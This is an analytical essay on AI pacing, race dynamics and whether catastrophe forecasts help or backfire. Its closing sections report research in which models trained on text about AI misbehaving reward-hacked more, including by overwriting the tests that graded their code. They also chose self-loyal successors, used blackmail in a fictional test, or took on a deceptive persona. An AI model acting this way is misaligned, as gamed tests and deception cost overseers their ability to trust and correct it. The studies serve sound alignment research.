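Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good practices spread through a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes exert similar pressure.

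Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates mention a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much the practice matters to recruits. His more basic objection is that Anthropic, by staying at the front, pushes its rivals to go faster as well as to be safer, and that its standard of safety is badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field as well as giving Anthropic more influence. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, but nobody can observe how fast the industry would have moved without Anthropic.

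Outside evaluation is the best example of a practice that rivals may have adopted in 2026 by following one developer. In September, Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, and within about three weeks all six signers of the accord had accepted an outside auditor or evaluator. Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to his own. However, the President had called the companies together, so it is unclear how much Anthropic's example contributed. An outside auditor also does not necessarily have the same access as an employee.

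Competition for researchers seems unlikely to make rivals copy a slowdown. A company can give evaluators access, attract cautious researchers and still release its next model on time. If it delays the model, it may attract the same researchers but lose customers to a faster rival. Amodei's evidence concerns practices that help a company compete, and he gives no example of a rival that slowed its research because Anthropic had done so.

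### Making regulation possible

Restraint could also spread through the law. A company that has tried a waiting period can show legislators how it works, and it gains if they impose the same burden on its rivals. Amodei presents Anthropic's actions as first steps towards a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without human involvement), and pacing of the frontier. Lifland supports the first three elements and thinks it is useful for Anthropic to practise the waiting period, even if it lasts only 14 days.

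Amodei recommends that everyone start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait Anthropic has adopted on its own is between a sixth and a quarter as long. This shorter wait is an experiment, but the gap is also roughly what one would expect from a company that would accept a stricter rule if its rivals had to follow it too.

Voluntary steps could instead make a law less likely, if politicians decide that the companies have already dealt with the problem. Sacks's reaction to the accord shows how that might happen. But Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. A vote in Congress would make it much clearer whether the steps of 2026 helped or delayed regulation.

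Competition law might prevent companies from agreeing to slow down even if they all wanted to, so their continued racing does not prove that they would reject a common rule. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, and Amodei warned in September that some useful forms of coordination would need the government's support.

### Whether a domestic slowdown hands the lead to China

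A rule that binds every American company removes the worry about domestic rivals but does not bind Chinese developers. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and because he believes AI has great benefits and can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He wants to slow down without giving up the lead, and expects the right choices to make the risks "very small".

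In September Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two through a slowdown, but in November he put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If China kept its present pace, a slowdown of one to two years would use up the whole lead or exceed it by as much as 18 months. The plan therefore also requires slowing China. Amodei favours export controls on chips, and Mowshowitz, who agrees that the United States can take reasonable precautions, supports three bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass for this purpose. If Chinese developers learn partly by studying American models, slower American progress would also slow them somewhat.

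Lifland thinks that making the risk very small probably requires an international agreement. He notes that Amodei never says outright that a domestic slowdown is enough, but that Amodei seems to think it is, because he rarely mentions international coordination. That may be a little unfair, since Amodei's September plan included global coordination as its third step. His November essay also praises a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though the hotline doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

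The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while also trying to slow China down. China might not follow the pause, but the United States would lose only part of its lead by trying. If that lead were 6 to 12 months, three months of talks would use up between a quarter and a half of it.

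A pause would also be more convincing than a warning, because a government that only wanted a head start would be much less willing to stop its own research. Beijing could still use the pause to catch up, and its response went untested in 2026 because the United States never paused.

Some of the July signers agreed that domestic action isn't enough. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing works only if done internationally and could make things worse if done badly. The two sides are closer on what to do first. The AI Futures Project accepts in *How to pace the US frontier* that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although its *AI 2040* scenario puts international coordination first. They still disagree about how far a country can get alone. If one or two years of safety work would be enough, export controls might provide most of that time. If the work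 takes a decade, the only options are China's agreement or a much higher risk.

### What would settle it

Very little in the 2026 record helps distinguish a rival that followed a developer's restraint from one that carried on. A company gives up almost nothing by supporting a slowdown in public, and doing so may please its staff. The most important work happens inside companies, where a developer could train a stronger model for months before anyone outside knew. The models released in the autumn depended largely on earlier decisions, so a rival that decided in September to slow down might still have kept releasing models until the new year.

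Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that rivals are following the developer's restraint. The observer puts the probability of a major release within seven weeks at 80% if they are following and 95% if they aren't. Seeing a release should lower the observer's probability that they are following only to about 46%, so counting releases would take a long time to settle the question.

How each company divides its computing power would be much better evidence. An independent auditor who received the figures every month could see whether a rival was following the restraint by reducing the share used for capability research, or treating it as an opportunity and raising that share. Companies should also report total capability spending, since a growing company could cut the share and still do more research. In Gan's model, if one of three developers cut its share from 50% to 10%, the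 other two would go only from 50% to 46%, which an auditor might struggle to distinguish from ordinary variation. If the first developer almost stopped capability research, the other two would go to 35%, which an auditor would easily notice.

Auditors could also record when each company starts a large training run and how soon it uses a new model for research. If OpenAI or Google adopted its own waiting period without a law or an accident to explain it, that would be good evidence for Amodei's view. A company's support for a bill requiring a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would be more informative than its praise for pacing, because the company would have to comply if the bill passed.

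Anthropic began its delay in November but announced it only on the 30th, which allows an unusually clear test of whether rivals followed. Unless the news leaked, rivals who changed course earlier that month were reacting to something else, such as their own accidents or a fall in investors' confidence. An auditor with monthly figures from before and after the announcement could check whether rivals' research slowed only after they learned of the delay.

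## Whether warnings of catastrophe change behaviour

OpenAI paused some of its training in September 2026 after an accident, and Anthropic delayed a training run in November without having had an accident. Forecasts of human extinction had reached millions of people by then, but the dates don't show whether the forecasts influenced either company. The effects of election forecasts are easier to study, because researchers can show different numbers to different people and compare how they behave.

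### How forecasts affect voters

For *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes asked 4,151 Americans about a made-up Senate race. They showed each person a candidate's projected share of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning, or both. With typical polling errors, a projected 55% of the vote corresponds to an 87% chance of winning, so the two figures contain nearly the same information. People who saw only the 55% expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while people who saw only the 87% expected a landslide, with 64.6% of the vote.

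A second experiment used a game to test behaviour. Each of 1,171 players started with $15 and played five rounds. Voting cost $1, and players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before each vote, they saw a randomly chosen projected vote share and chance of winning. When the chance of winning was 70% instead of 50%, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1). At 90%, it fell by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). Low chances of winning reduced voting about as much as high ones. The projected vote share had no detectable effect.

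Players seem to have judged roughly whether their vote might matter, and weren't simply maximising their winnings. Turning a loss into a win was worth $4, so a vote was worth its price only if it had more than a 25% chance of deciding the round. In the first experiment, about 93% of people said they would vote whichever forecast they saw, so a survey of intentions could easily have missed the effect.

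A forecasting mistake in 2018 provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. On the night of that year's congressional elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House, because its model gave too much weight to partial counts. The odds on a betting market rose above 50%, and yields on American government bonds rose by a few hundredths of a percentage point. The episode resembled an experiment, because the mistake changed the forecast without changing the election. But traders could see the same partial counts and may have misread them independently of the forecast.

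If people react to AI forecasts in the same way, a higher forecast won't always make them more careful. The players tried hardest when the result looked uncertain. A forecast of 50% might therefore lead developers and officials to do more than one of 5% would, while 95% might persuade them that nothing they did would matter. The game involved low stakes and no civic duty, so the effect of AI forecasts may differ in size.

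### A pandemic forecast and its missing condition

On 16 March 2020, Imperial College London released *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which estimated how many people Covid-19 would kill under different policies. It projected that, without any control measures, about 81% of people in Great Britain and the United States would catch the virus, and about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States would die from it, according to *Impact assessment of non pharmaceutical interventions NPIs to reduce COVID 19 mortality* (2020), a review from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine.

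Mitigation, which meant isolating the sick and protecting those most at risk, would roughly halve deaths. Suppression also required everyone to keep their distance and schools and universities to close, and it could make infections fall quickly. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time".

The forecast of 510,000 deaths in Britain assumed that the country would do nothing to control a deadly epidemic, which was never likely. In public argument, people often dropped this condition and treated the figure as a plain prediction. Read that way, it was badly wrong, since far fewer people died in the first wave. But the conditional forecast was never tested, because Britain did react.

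The British government wrote on its web page for the report that the modelling had informed policy in the UK and other countries. A reader who wrote to the BMJ about *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* went further and called the predicted deaths one of the main reasons for suppression in Britain, the United States and France. In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, the philosophers van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) suggest that the model may have influenced scientific advice, government policy and individual behaviour. They argue that such influence can make a model's predictions inaccurate, but that a model can also succeed by changing the course of an epidemic.

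*Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Imperial BRC, 2020) later estimated that 3.2 million people in 11 European countries would have died by 4 May 2020 without measures such as lockdowns. It estimated that the measures saved about 3.1 million of them, including 470,000 in the UK. The 3.2 million comes from a model, since nobody could observe a Europe without lockdowns. Even without an order, some people would have stayed at home.

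Even if the estimate is right, it measures the effect of the lockdowns rather than the effect of the March report. British ministers could already see overcrowded hospitals in Italy. If the report led them to act a week earlier than they otherwise would have, only the lives saved by that week can be attributed to it.

Frightening information may also have made some people less careful. In *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues randomly showed people the upper end of experts' estimates of how infectious the virus was, the lower end, or neither. The more infectious people believed the virus to be, the less willing they were to take precautions, perhaps because infection seemed unavoidable. An alarming forecast could therefore push a government towards a lockdown while making some citizens give up on precautions.

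### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

A warning that works can remove the evidence that it was right. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, use the example of hospitals that predict which patients will soon have to come back. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% chance of returning, and the hospital gives them extra care that cuts this to 10%, so about 10 return. If engineers then train a new model on those records without accounting for the extra care, it will predict a 10% chance for similar patients. The hospital will stop giving such patients extra care, and about 40 in every 100 will return.

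A harmful warning can look accurate because of the harm it causes. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw treatment. The patient then dies, and the prediction looks correct even if the treatment would have worked.

Hospitals can partly solve this problem by recording who received extra care. They can also compare patients whose predicted risk was just high enough to qualify for it with patients who just missed out, since the two groups are otherwise much alike. A disaster that threatens everyone at once has no such comparison group.

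Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, and programmers warned that this "year 2000 problem" would make the programs fail when 1999 became 2000. Governments and companies spent large sums on repairs, and few serious failures followed. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been small. Sceptics pointed out that countries that had done much less also had few failures. But many of those countries depended less on old software and could use products that foreign companies had already repaired.

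Suppose a government hears that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 30% if it does nothing and 5% if it regulates. It regulates, and no catastrophe happens. That outcome had a 95% chance if the warning was right and a 100% chance if there was never any danger, so it is almost no evidence against the warning. Many voters might still take it as proof that the rules were unnecessary. Data on smaller accidents could also mislead them, because if testing rules prevent most of these accidents, later records will understate how dangerous untested systems are.

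### Do warnings bring regulation or investment?

Forecasts of AI catastrophe attract attention. Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, describes getting dozens of press requests in a couple of days in September 2026, after prominent people in technology made alarming predictions about AI. Véliz discusses the example of a forecast that AI has a greater than 10% chance of destroying humanity by 2030, and advises readers to ask what the evidence is and who benefits if people believe it. In the same week, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, cited recent reports of AI's destructive power as a reason to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

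If legislators follow this advice, the forecasts will have helped to make themselves wrong. But it will be hard to tell how much they contributed, because the most alarming forecasts appeared in the same months as serious accidents. A similar difficulty arises with climate change. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* attributes the growth of green technology and climate regulation largely to scientists' warnings, but solar panels also became much cheaper, and some countries wanted to import less fuel.

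Warnings could also speed up AI development. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that when people in the industry say their products could wipe out humanity, they are really claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. The article adds, correctly, that the warnings haven't hurt business, but this is weak evidence that they helped. Investors may have ignored the warnings and looked at revenue, or the warnings may have put off a few investors while many more invested for other reasons.

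Eliezer Yudkowsky is best known for warning that artificial general intelligence would kill everyone. In a 2023 post linked in the forum discussion *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, Sam Altman credited him with doing more than anyone else to accelerate its development. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky interested many people in the field, helped DeepMind get funding and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was there when OpenAI started and should know what influenced its founders, but he can't know whether others would have built the same technology a year or two later.

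### Talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race can be dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it can make governments feel less secure and discourage them from cooperating on safety. The supposed "missile gap" of the Cold War is a precedent. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States was actually ahead, but the belief helped justify a large American build-up.

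*Situational Awareness* was suggested in the forum discussion as a possible AI example. In this 2024 series of essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted superintelligence within about a decade and argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China. People who already favoured a race may have found the essays useful, so the essays' popularity doesn't show that they changed anyone's plans.

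A warning that AI will be extremely powerful can make a government more afraid of both catastrophe and losing. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, where a safe win is worth 1, suppose two evenly matched states put the harm from a catastrophe at 1 and the winner's advantage at 0.7. They can keep a joint pause because the harm is above the threshold of about 0.8. Suppose both states then read a report and conclude that the harm is 1.5 and the winner's advantage is 1. The threshold rises to about 1.6, so each state does better by racing whatever the other does, and the pause ends even though both fear catastrophe more than before.

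A report that made catastrophe seem worse without making winning seem more rewarding would have made the pause more secure. Forecasters could therefore reduce the danger of weakening a pause by saying less about the rewards of winning, but they can't avoid the subject entirely, since AI that could defeat humanity could presumably also defeat a rival state.

### Warnings that become training data

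AI developers train their systems on huge amounts of internet text, including research papers, news stories and science fiction about AI that deceives people or seizes power. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), the researcher Alexander Turner suggested that a powerful model trained on predictions that AI will have bad goals is more likely to adopt such goals.

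Hu, Wright and colleagues tested a related idea at Anthropic in 2025, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers used an AI model to write two sets of documents, one about a Claude that often hacks its rewards and one about a Claude that never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but did not demonstrate it. Before training on either set, Anthropic's Haiku model hacked 4.1% of its tasks. Training on the first set raised this to 7.2%, and training on the second lowered it to 2.9%.

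The researchers then applied realistic post-training, the stage that teaches a model to act as a helpful assistant. This removed nearly all of the increase in the most harmful behaviour, such as overwriting the tests that graded the model's code, though small effects on milder behaviour sometimes remained. The experiment also used far more text about one habit of one model than the internet is likely to contain.

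In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four small models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one situation, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI must choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

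| Training text | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus 1% about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus 1% about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary discussion of AI seems to have made the models more likely to choose the misaligned action, since removing it from the training data lowered the rate by 14 to 18 percentage points. But the filter removed fiction about evil robots and general discussion of AI as well as serious warnings, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from forecasts of catastrophe. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so rates of 45% and 51% look more like guessing than a preference for misaligned actions.

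After post-training and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about AI behaving well. The model trained on extra documents about AI behaving badly chose it less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, although bad examples added late in training could have a lasting effect. Their models were far weaker than the leading ones and had much simpler post-training, and choosing between two written answers is very different from acting in the world.

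Anthropic has found that good examples also help much stronger models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI behaving well. This reduced how often the model used blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%. They think the model most likely learned from science fiction to expect AI to behave badly, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because good stories might have helped wherever the bad behaviour came from.

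The closest real case involves published safety research. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Anthropic's account that, during training, Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's earlier experiments. Anthropic thought this was probably because the model had been trained on the published transcripts, and it took further steps to remove the behaviour. The transcripts showed in detail how a model deceived its trainers, whereas a forecast of a 10% risk of catastrophe gives no such example.

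Turner also notes that many of the faults researchers now find in AI closely match faults that people had predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may be looking mainly for what they expect, or the predictions may have helped cause the faults. The last possibility is the same problem the hospital faced.

In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, gives several reasons to keep writing about the danger. The group expects post-training to matter more than pretraining, and thinks a single scenario adds very little to the training data. Tice and colleagues' results partly support this view. The extra text in the main stage of training came to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), equivalent to 100,000 scenarios of 50,000 tokens each. The results are less reassuring about the combined influence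 of everything people write about AI, and they show that simple post-training doesn't remove all of that influence.

The AI Futures Project also argues that if the effect is real, companies should filter their training data or add good examples to it, and that nobody else needs to stop discussing AI risk. This seems right, especially since adding good examples worked better than filtering and lowered average scores on tests of general ability by only 2 to 4 points. Talk of a race is harder to counter because nobody can filter what presidents and investors read.

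### How much influence a forecast would need

A forecast could influence policy and still barely change the risk. Suppose the risk is 30% without regulation and 5% with it, and each percentage point in the published forecast raises the chance of regulation by half a point, starting from zero. Each point in the forecast then lowers the risk by only an eighth of a point. The forecast that correctly accounts for its own effect is about 26.7%, and the chance of regulation is only about 13%. To lower the risk to 15%, each point in the forecast would have to raise the chance of regulation by four points.

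Talk of a race could cancel a modest benefit from warnings. If each percentage point in the forecast also made developers hurry enough to add an eighth of a point to the risk, the correct forecast would be 30% again. An observer would see no overall effect, although the forecast had changed both policy and the race. None of the evidence from elections, the pandemic or AI training shows how large either effect is, so it is uncertain whether warnings raise or lower the risk overall.

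### Measuring the effect on policy

An experiment with legislators could estimate the first effect. Researchers would randomly assign legislators to receive a briefing with either a high or a low estimate of AI risk, then use public records to see who sponsored or voted for AI bills over the next year. Votes would be better evidence than stated intentions. Both briefings could be truthful because experts disagree about the risk, as the 2022 forecasting tournament showed. Another group could receive a conditional forecast, to test whether legislators do more when they can see what a policy would achieve.

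If about half of legislators would support a bill anyway, researchers would need about 390 in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Congress, with 535 members, is too small for such a study, but the 7,000 or so American state legislators are more than enough. Detecting a difference as small as the 3.4 points in the voting game would require nearly all of them. Legislators in the same state also talk to each other, so researchers might have to give everyone in a state the same briefing, which would make small effects even harder to detect.

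A similar experiment could measure how talk of an AI race affects officials' choices. Every official would receive the same risk estimate, but only half would also read that a rival country was about to take the lead. All of them would then divide a budget between a faster national AI programme and negotiations with the rival. Any extra spending on the programme by those who read about the rival would measure the effect, though only in an exercise.

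Researchers could also look for forecasts that changed when the world had not, as FiveThirtyEight's did in 2018. In 2025, for example, the AI Futures Project changed its date for automated coding because it had improved its model. If investors reacted to such a change within hours, when little else had happened, the forecast probably caused the reaction. The effect on laws would be much harder to isolate, because a bill takes months to pass and AI companies may have several accidents in that time.
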